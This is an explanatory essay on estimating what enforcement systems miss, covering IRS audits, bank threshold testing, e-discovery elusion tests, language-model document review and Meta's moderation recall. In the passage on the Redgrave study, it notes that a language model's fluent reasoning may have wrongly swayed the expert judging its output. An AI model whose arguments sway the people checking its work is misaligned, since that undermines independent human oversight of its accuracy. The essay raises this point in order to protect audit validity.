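The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, chooses most of its audits because something about the return looks wrong. These audits can't show how much tax goes unpaid overall. Suppose a tax authority receives a million returns, audits the 10,000 most suspicious and finds that 7,000 understate the tax due. The total number of returns that understate tax would be 7,000 if all the others were honest, but 700,000 if the others understated tax as often as the audited ones.

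The IRS has audited some taxpayers at random since 1964. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Closing the gap* (2007), it retired its original programme after a 1988 study and created a successor, the National Research Program, in 2000. The new programme selected about 46,000 people and required 41,000 of them to go through their returns and supporting documents face to face with an examiner.

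The results help the IRS estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts it at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of the tax owed. The 15% is closer to a prevalence than a miss rate, because it includes unpaid tax that the IRS later finds and collects.

Random audits cover mostly individuals. The IRS had no random sample of large corporations, but it audited so many of them in the ordinary way that it could use calculations to compensate. The estimate for individuals would be more comprehensive if it covered the informal economy and offshore evasion, according to a Treasury inspector's report reproduced in Tax Notes' *TIGTA Recommends IRS Revamp Its Tax Gap Calculations*.

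### Adjusting for what auditors overlook

Even a thorough auditor may not notice that a taxpayer was paid in cash. Detection-controlled estimation, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed around 1990, adjusts for such oversights. It separates two probabilities:

Chance that an audit finds a violation = chance that there is one × chance that the auditor notices it

Researchers estimate the chance of a violation from features of the return, such as the type of income, and the chance of detecting it from features of the auditor, such as experience. They can separate the two because some auditors find more than others on similar returns. Suppose one auditor finds unreported income on 30% of returns, and another finds it on 20% of a comparable set. The taxpayers didn't know who would audit them, so the second auditor probably missed at least a third of the cases in that set.

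The comparison doesn't show how much the better auditor overlooks. If she notices everything, 30% of the taxpayers had unreported income, but if she notices only three-quarters of the cases, 40% did. The final estimate therefore depends on the model's assumptions as well as the audits.

The IRS has used this method since its estimates for tax year 2001. The adjustment raises estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, which implies that auditors found about 52% of it by value. The other $133 billion, which is inferred rather than observed, is more than a quarter of the tax gap. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why its auditors apparently overlook so much. In July 2025 the IRS reported that it was developing a new method with an external group, for use in the estimates due in summer 2026.

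An organisation that samples items its enforcer has passed could make a similar comparison by assigning them to reviewers at random. If one reviewer finds twice as many violations as another, the second may be missing half of the violations in their share, unless the first is flagging items that break no rules.

### AI in the choice of audits

The IRS is also testing AI models that help select returns for the research audits. Examiners still judge the returns, so a poor model would make the estimate less precise without biasing it, as in any properly weighted stratified sample.

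GAO's updates on the project show that the IRS has since documented how it chose the models and set their risk levels. It also listed types of returns for which the models are unsuitable. But in May 2025, officials said work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

The IRS plans to evaluate the new method using several factors, including how many audits end with no change to the tax due. Fewer such audits would spare honest taxpayers some trouble but would not show that the estimate had improved.

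If a tax authority let a language model judge the returns as well, it would need to adjust for what the model missed. Comparing several models would underestimate the missed income if they all missed the same kinds.

### Bank transactions below the line

Banks have to watch for money laundering and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Their monitoring software usually applies rules, called scenarios, each with a threshold. One scenario might raise an alert about any customer who deposits more than $50,000 in cash in a month. Investigators look into the alerts, so they learn how many were justified but not how many launderers stayed under the threshold.

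In below-the-line testing, a bank also reviews customers just under its alert threshold. Suppose the threshold is $50,000 in deposits, and 1,000 customers deposited between $40,000 and $50,000. Investigators review 200 of them at random and consider 12, or 6%, suspicious, which suggests about 60 in the whole band. The bank might then lower the threshold to $40,000 and test the next band down.

New York's rules give banks a legal reason to do below-the-line testing. The New York Department of Financial Services issued a regulation, Part 504, after investigating how well institutions complied with laws on money laundering and sanctions, according to its *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*. ACAMS Today's *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (2021) says banks must document their scenarios and the "underlying assumptions,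 parameters, and thresholds", and keep analysing whether these are still relevant. The regulation doesn't prescribe below-the-line testing by name, but the test is a natural way to show that a threshold is reasonable.

The rule requires a senior compliance officer or the board of directors to certify compliance every year. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Validating AML Models* notes that the rule carries no criminal penalties, but that certification can increase directors' and senior officers' risk of personal liability. Much of the rest was familiar to banks. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2017) described the rule as a culmination of existing guidance and past enforcement, including federal guidance on managing model risk.

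Below-the-line testing, like a review limited to enforcer A's borderline passes, finds near misses but not violations that the software scores as harmless. If a gang splits $200,000 evenly among 25 accounts, each receives $8,000. That is far below the $40,000 band, so none of the accounts can enter the sample. Another launderer might use false invoices and bank transfers, which a scenario about cash does not examine.

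To learn about accounts outside the band, the bank would have to sample some at random. If one in 1,000 were involved in laundering, investigators would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including even one, and they would also have to recognise it. Investigators can decide whether activity looks suspicious enough to report, but they often don't find out whether it was laundering, so their judgments are a weaker reference than those in a tax audit.

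Banks generally don't publish the results of these tests, and banking has no equivalent of the tax gap that outsiders could check them against.

If a bank used a language model to dismiss alerts before investigators saw them, the model could dismiss some that were truly suspicious. The dismissed alerts would all be above the threshold, so a below-the-line test would not include them, and the bank would need a separate random sample of dismissals. If the model replaced the scenarios altogether and output only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", there would be no threshold to sample below.

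### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In many lawsuits, each side must search its files and hand over the documents the other side has validly requested. A large company may have millions of files, so its lawyers often use software to decide which ones to read. With a method called continuous active learning, the software ranks the documents, lawyers judge whether the top ones are relevant, and the software learns from their decisions and reranks the rest. The lawyers stop when they find few new relevant documents. They never read the remainder, which is called the discard pile or null set.

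Lawyers can't reliably judge when they have found enough documents. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents. They had found only 20%, according to *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024).

In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discard pile. The share that is relevant, called the elusion rate, is the pile's false omission rate. They use it to calculate recall. If the result seems acceptable, they present it to the other side or the court as evidence that the search was adequate.

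As in the Biomet litigation, a low elusion rate can accompany poor recall when relevant documents are rare. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, defends these tests with an example. Reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The elusion rate is then probably between 0.06% and 0.81%, so a pile of 100,000 would contain 60 to 810 relevant documents. The article puts recall between 83% and 99%, which implies that the lawyers had already found about 4,000 relevant documents.

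If they had found only 400, exactly the same sample would put recall between 33% and 87%:

| | 4,000 relevant documents found | 400 relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | 0.06% to 0.81% | 0.06% to 0.81% |
| Relevant documents left | 60 to 810 | 60 to 810 |
| Recall | 83% to 99% | 33% to 87% |

The lawyers can also lower the elusion rate without finding any more relevant documents. If they added 900,000 obviously irrelevant newsletters to the pile, the rate would fall to a tenth of its previous value and recall would stay the same.

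A court-appointed special master raised this problem in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 case in Illinois. According to the law firm Sidley's account of his decision, the plaintiff's elusion rate of 0.08% might be "misleading" because its discard pile contained so many irrelevant documents. The plaintiff's sample had found two relevant documents but none of the 28 that a later search found. He ordered the plaintiff to hand over 18 more from another search. The 28 documents showed that a discard pile can hold useful documents even when its elusion rate is close to zero. They were not evidence of bad sampling, because even a sound random sample will usually miss any particular 28 documents in a large pile.

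### When the lawyers reject relevant documents

The elusion test has a separate weakness, which has nothing to do with rarity. It samples only documents that nobody has read, so it can't find those that a lawyer read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the effect with an invented review of five million documents:

| | Judged relevant | Judged irrelevant | Never read |
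|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who sampled only the unread documents would calculate recall as 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups shows that the review found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%. The example is extreme because reviewers rejected more relevant documents than they accepted. Douglas Forrest, who wrote it, has also advised plaintiffs who wanted courts to require the fuller test.

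O'Halloran and colleagues, however, studied 169,000 documents from a real lawsuit, over the failure of an Irish insurance company. Ten barristers judged the documents for ten groups of requests, using two competing software tools. For one tool, the researchers compared the elusion test with an independent reviewer's blind check, which also covered the barristers' decisions. In the largest discrepancy that ACEDS reports, recall was estimated at 91% with the elusion test and 55% with the fuller check. Two of the researchers, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, had developed the other tool, so they had an interest in how the tools compared. That matters less for the comparison between tests, because both tests concerned the same reviews.

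Some American courts now require the fuller check. In a 2018 case about chicken prices, Grossman, acting as special master, ordered samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from the three groups in the table. A court adopted that design in 2024 for lawsuits against Uber over sexual assaults on passengers.

The judge in a case about insulin prices did so too, in April 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). The defendant, Express Scripts, had proposed an elusion test that left out documents it had already quality-checked. She feared leaving them out would make its recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable". But she declined to set a stopping point for the review in advance, and she accepted the company's aim of at least 70% recall as reasonable at that stage.

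### The recall of language-model review

Lawyers have also begun to let language models judge documents directly. Keeling's *Results Are In* summarises a 2026 study by his law firm, Redgrave, that compared one such tool, Relativity aiR for Review, with active learning and a team of contract lawyers. Both methods were used to review 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it bore on whether a company had complied with federal requirements, so mentioning opioids was not enough. An expert read a random 1,000 of the documents without seeing either method's results and judged 73 relevant.

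| | Active learning and contract lawyers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64% | 88% |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |
| Elusion rate, all rejected documents | 3% | 1% |
| Lawyers' time | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

The active-learning workflow missed over a third of the relevant documents, even though its elusion rate was only 3%. Its own elusion test covered only unread documents and found no relevant ones, giving a reported recall of 100%. That figure was nearly right for the software alone. Figures in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) imply that the software had shown the contract lawyers 71 of the 73 relevant documents, but the lawyers rejected 24 of those 71.

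Cormack and Grossman argue that the study compared unlike things, because the active-learning workflow counted a document only if a contract lawyer agreed that it was relevant, while the language model's choices were not checked this way. If the check applied to both methods, active learning would have 64% recall and the language model 59.5%. Without the check, active learning would have 97.2% recall and the language model 88%.

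Cormack and Grossman are right that much of the gap came from the contract lawyers. But the 97.2% makes active learning look better than it was, since the company would have to hand over 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. By the expert's judgement, roughly nine in ten of them were irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman concede that reviewing so many would probably cost too much to be proportionate. Their better evidence is that a cheaper form of active learning, which they also developed, roughly matched the language model after training on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions.

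All these figures depend on one expert's judgments. He and the contract lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier comparisons of professional reviewers in which this overlap was 16% to 35%. Even when the same expert judged documents twice, the overlap was only 60% to 81%.

After the blind review, the Redgrave researchers showed their expert the language model's reasoning for 151 documents that it had marked relevant and he had not. He changed his mind about ten. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that, if these changes were corrections, the expert had missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents by his own revised standard. But a fluent explanation might instead have persuaded him wrongly. No second expert judged the ten documents, and nobody tested whether an AI's arguments could also persuade him to reject documents he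 had accepted.

An audit of a language model needs human judgements that the model has not influenced. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) say that a recall estimate is valid only if those judgements are independent, and propose mixing blind checks into the review. Blinding also prevents a problem with ordinary elusion tests, where reviewers know that every document they see has already been rejected and may be quicker to reject it again.

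If a language model labels every document and nobody filters the ones it selects, an elusion sample can cover all its misses. If lawyers then reject some of the selected documents, the sample must include those too. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends a single sample across the whole collection when a review combines several methods.

The Redgrave result comes from one case and one set of model instructions, which the firm has kept confidential. A model might also do worse on an obscure dispute than on the widely reported opioid litigation. Courts have given little guidance. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) said that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents to hand over.

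### Who makes the checks happen

The IRS measures unpaid tax because the government wants to know how much revenue it is losing. It publishes the estimate, so other bodies can criticise the method. GAO made six recommendations in 2024, and the IRS agreed to all six and had completed three by August 2025. But nobody has to act on the estimate itself. GAO found that the plan for spending the IRS's extra funding did not address underpayment by sole proprietors, one of the largest areas of noncompliance.

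A bank tests its thresholds because the law requires it to justify them and an officer or the board has to sign the certificate. Those who sign have good reason to make sure the bank runs the tests and records the results, but less reason to search far below the thresholds, where they might find violations the bank had overlooked for years.

In a lawsuit, the opposing party wants the missing documents and can hire its own expert to challenge the search. This is probably why lawyers have argued in such detail about which documents to sample. But the judge in the insulin case said she was reluctant to impose one side's methods on the other, and a poorly funded opponent may be unable to challenge a recall figure. Still, the plaintiffs in that case obtained a sample of the full collection before the review began. People harmed by violations that a social media platform misses generally have no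 comparable way to demand such a sample.

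## When is checking only the flags enough, and how should review time be split?

Few organisations can check everything, and some have good reasons to spend most of their reviewers' time on flags. Wrongful flags harm people, some misses are discovered without an audit, and some rules hardly matter. Reading people's private messages to look for misses can also do harm. How strong these reasons are depends on the rule.

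### Wrongful flags harm identifiable people

When a platform wrongly removes a post, the author loses a chance to speak and others lose the chance to read it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, cites leaked documents showing that Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. If that is a share of the systems' deletions, their precision was 23%. EFF also quotes a 2020 report in which Human Rights Watch warned that nobody knows how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing through such removals.

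EFF wants companies to follow the Santa Clara Principles, which say that they should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. A platform could reasonably respond by setting a very high threshold and accepting low recall, though it would still have to measure recall to know how much violating content it was missing. A platform may also have poor precision and poor recall at once. The same leaked documents showed that Meta's systems often failed to detect hate speech.

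Flags need regular checks because a fault can suddenly cause many wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that very briefly more than doubled the company's false positives in late 2025. Faults can also cause misses. Earlier that year, a different bug reduced the number of posts that Facebook acted on under its rule against organised hate.

### Misses that come to light, and rules that hardly matter

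If a bank knows that its customers report 95% of unauthorized card payments, it can use their reports to estimate how much fraud it missed, and has little need to sample the payments it approved. It still needs some evidence for the 95%, such as an occasional survey in which customers check old statements. This method doesn't work for padded expense claims, because hardly anyone reports them.

For minor rules, a company can ask whether any plausible recall figure would change what it does. Suppose an AI system checks that employees name their files correctly. If the company wouldn't change the system whether it caught 30% or 90% of the bad names, measuring recall would waste time. The company should ask again if the file names are used differently, for instance if lawyers start relying on them to find documents for a lawsuit.

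### Private messages

To audit a messaging service's passes, reviewers would have to read private conversations. With enforcer A's figures, they would read about 230 innocent messages for each violation they found. Meta's prevalence figures cover more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram but exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct.

Privacy is the best reason not to sample unflagged items. A messaging service can still plant violations in messages between its own test accounts, or invite users to submit messages they have received. Neither method measures recall across all messages, so the service should state that its recall is unknown and not treat good precision as a substitute.

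### Rules that people read differently

If reviewers disagree about what a rule means, the number of misses depends on whose reading the auditor adopts. Suppose three people judge each sampled item. Enforcer A has 4,800 correct flags and 1,700 misses if all three must agree that an item is a violation, but 5,900 correct flags and 16,000 misses if one vote is enough.

| | All three agree | At least one agrees |
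|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 98% |
| Recall | 74% | 27% |

Precision changes too, but recall changes much more, because the large set of passed posts includes many that one person in three would condemn. The objection therefore has some merit, and an auditor can address it by publishing both figures. Disagreement about other violations doesn't excuse an enforcer for missing many of the ones everyone recognises.

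Changes in how reviewers label samples can shift measured prevalence as much as real changes in what users post. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes this rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label its samples.

### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta deliberately gave up some recall for precision. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed a post, and would focus them on illegal content and severe violations. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for somebody to report a post. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said the company would "catch less bad stuff". Meta also dropped some of its restrictions on posts about topics such as immigration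 and gender.

EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, but the campaign group CCDH warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying.

Meta had good reason to worry about precision. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. By the summer, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

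A company can make fewer mistaken removals without improving its precision, just by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Its actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Removing half as many posts at the same precision would have halved Meta's mistakes. Social Media Today complained that Meta was letting more violations through and presenting this as a success.

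Meta's precision probably improved. The estimate for December 2024 implies 80% to 90%, though it left out large spam attacks and may not be comparable with later figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

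The worldwide figures are also of little use for judging individual rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that overall precision mostly reflects the rules the company enforces most often. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts that incite violence. It could therefore have poor precision on incitement and still report an overall figure above 90%.

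Meta reports that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More such posts, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
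| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

In its report for the second quarter of 2025, Meta gives no figure but attributes a further rise in prevalence to the changes it made to reduce mistakes. Measured prevalence tripled in 18 months, and Meta says its efforts to improve precision contributed to the increase. Outsiders can't tell how much they contributed, because Meta also changed how it labels the samples.

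For other violations, steady prevalence doesn't show that Meta reduced its mistakes without lowering recall. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric because, unlike the share of removals it makes before any user complains, it reflects what the company missed. But prevalence can stay the same while recall falls. If enforcer A's correct flags drop by half, to 2,850, and its misses stay at 4,300, the share of violations among its passes hardly changes, but its recall falls from 57% to 40%.

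In that example, total violations have fallen, which can easily happen when a company narrows its rules. Posts that Meta now allows no longer count towards prevalence, even if more people see them.

Meta has reported recall to the EU for the second half of 2025 but has published no comparable figure from before the change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much recall it gave up. The tradeoff may not be permanent, since better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

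Meta still publishes figures that are easy to mistake for recall. In October 2026 it said it had found more than 97% of the 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content it acted on before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India*. The 97% leaves out any content Meta never found. Meta also said it now runs AI searches for material its earlier systems missed. If it published how much these searches find, outsiders could at least calculate an upper limit on the earlier systems' recall.

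### Dividing 2,000 reviews

Suppose the auditor of enforcer A has time for 2,000 reviews a month, or about 17 hours of work on short posts. If she reviews only flags, she can estimate precision with a standard error of about half a percentage point, but she will learn nothing about recall. There could be anywhere from zero to 994,000 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 100% down to 0.6%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls such limits identification bounds, as distinct from confidence intervals.

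With 500 reviews of flags, the standard error of precision is still about one point, and she has 1,500 reviews left for passes. She would expect to find six or seven misses in those. If she finds six, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,460 to 8,630 total misses, so recall is between 40% and 80%. The table shows this split and others, with intervals based on a typical number of misses.

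| Flags reviewed | Passes reviewed | Standard error of precision | Misses found | Interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.5 points | none | none |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 4 | 36% to 84% |
| 500 | 1,500 | 1.0 points | 6 | 40% to 80% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 1.5 points | 8 | 40% to 75% |

An interval from 40% to 80% is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that the enforcer catches 90% of violations. If the auditor repeats the exercise every month for a year, she will have read 18,000 passes. If neither the enforcer nor the violations change much in that time, she can expect to find about 78 misses, which would narrow the interval for recall to between 51% and 63%.

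The method used to calculate the interval matters when there are so few misses. The usual normal approximation, which assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, would give a recall of 44% to 88% for the same six misses. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that intervals from this kind of approximation often include the true recall less frequently than they should. He also shows that small samples tend to overestimate recall. In one example, a search had found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%, but the average estimate was 31% when 100 documents were sampled from those retrieved and 100 from the rest. He warns that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have an incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to contain a miss.

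The auditor could narrow the interval with stratified sampling, grouping the passes by the enforcer's score before she samples them. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) reports that stratified sampling reduced the variance of accuracy estimates by over 65% in some cases. It also cautions that dividing the reviews equally between badly chosen groups can be worse than not grouping at all.

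### What should change the split

The harm of each error can guide the division. If the organisation wants the best estimate of the total harm from both kinds of error, the number of reviews for each group should be proportional to this product:

Harm per error × size of group × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of errors in the group. Without the harm term, the product is about 1,300 for A's flags and 65,200 for its passes. So if a wrongful flag and a miss do equal harm, only about 40 of the 2,000 reviews should go to flags. Assigning 500 reviews to flags is right if a wrongful flag is about 17 times as harmful as a miss, and an equal split is right if it is about 50 times as harmful. Even an organisation that cares far more about wrongful flags than about misses should therefore spend much of its review time on passes.

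This rule ignores other reasons to check flags, such as monitoring precision from month to month. With 40 flags checked, the standard error of precision would be about 3.4 percentage points, too large to detect most monthly changes. A few hundred flags is a sensible minimum for monitoring precision.

How precisely she can estimate recall also depends on how common violations are. If they were ten times as common and A performed as before, a sample of 500 passes would contain about 23 misses, and she could estimate recall at between 47% and 67%. If they were a tenth as common, even a sample of 1,500 passes would contain no misses about half the time, and recall could still be as low as 22% when she found none. In that case she would do better to combine several months' samples, or to rely more on stratified sampling and planted violations.

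Six misses are too few to compare authors, so an auditor who suspects selective leniency should set aside some review time for matched pairs.

Planted cases also help her follow up on what she finds. Five or six of the six misses would probably contain coded phrases, so she could plant 20 new posts with such phrases. If the enforcer catches none, it probably catches fewer than 17% of posts like these.

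### Who should draw and judge the sample

Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform's quality figures usually come from people who share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure. These people may misread a rule in the same way the system does, in which case neither an audit nor user reports would expose the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a more varied group of reviewers and regularly replacing the test cases, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

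An outsider should draw the sample, which should be able to include items that software dismissed before anyone saw them. Meta, for example, has used language models to remove posts from its review queues when the posts very likely broke no rules. Agarwal and colleagues also want someone outside the organisation to fix the sample size and the confidence level in advance, because a smaller audit is less likely to reveal a failure.

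Judging the items independently matters even more. The outside experts who asked Facebook in 2019 to publish its recall had seen confidential details of how it sampled, labelled and measured violations, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Such a review can show that a method is sound, but outsiders have to judge some of the same items to find out whether the company's reviewers misread a rule.

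A small recheck may not be enough. Suppose the in-house reviewers, like enforcer A, fail to recognise coded phrases. If outsiders rejudge 200 of the passes those reviewers cleared, they will find no coded violation about 46% of the time. They would need to rejudge about 760 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For short posts, the simplest solution is to have outsiders judge all 1,500 passes, which takes each of them less than 13 hours.

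Outside reviewers often disagree with platforms, though they can also misread rules and may lack context that staff have. The Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to independent settlement bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025. According to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users choose which disputes to bring, so the rate does not apply to ordinary decisions. Still, it suggests that a platform's own second review is a poor substitute for an outside one.

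### What a published recall figure should include

A recall figure is of little use unless readers know what it covers and how the organisation obtained it. It should come with at least the following:

- The population, meaning the rule, language, country, product and dates, and whether the figure counts items or views. Readers also need to know whether it covers the AI system alone or includes violations that people caught.
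- The number of flags and passes that reviewers read, how the auditor chose them and how many misses the reviewers found.
- The confidence interval and the method used to calculate it.
- The reference judgment: who judged the items, by which version of the rule, whether they could see the enforcer's verdict and how often they disagreed.

Agarwal and colleagues would also have the organisation state the model's version and whether the figure came from a sample, from complaints or from mere assertion. The organisation should also say whether anyone changed the enforcer or the audit's rules after seeing some of the results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives lower bounds on recall that are valid only if the system and the audit's rules were fixed beforehand. Those bounds also assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

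Meta's *Precision* (2025) meets some of these requirements for precision. It explains that people judge a sample of the content Meta acted on, that a third reviewer may settle disagreements, and that Meta expresses uncertainty as a 95% range. It does not give the sample size, and the headline figures for 2026 are rounded averages with no range.

The whole statement for enforcer A would fit in a paragraph. In March, A flagged 6,000 of a million English posts under the hate speech rule. An outside auditor drew 500 flags and 1,500 passes at random, and three outside reviewers judged them by majority vote without seeing A's verdicts. They upheld 475 of the flags and found six violations among the passes. A's precision is about 95% (exact 95% confidence interval 93% to 97%), and its recall is about 59% (40% to 80%).
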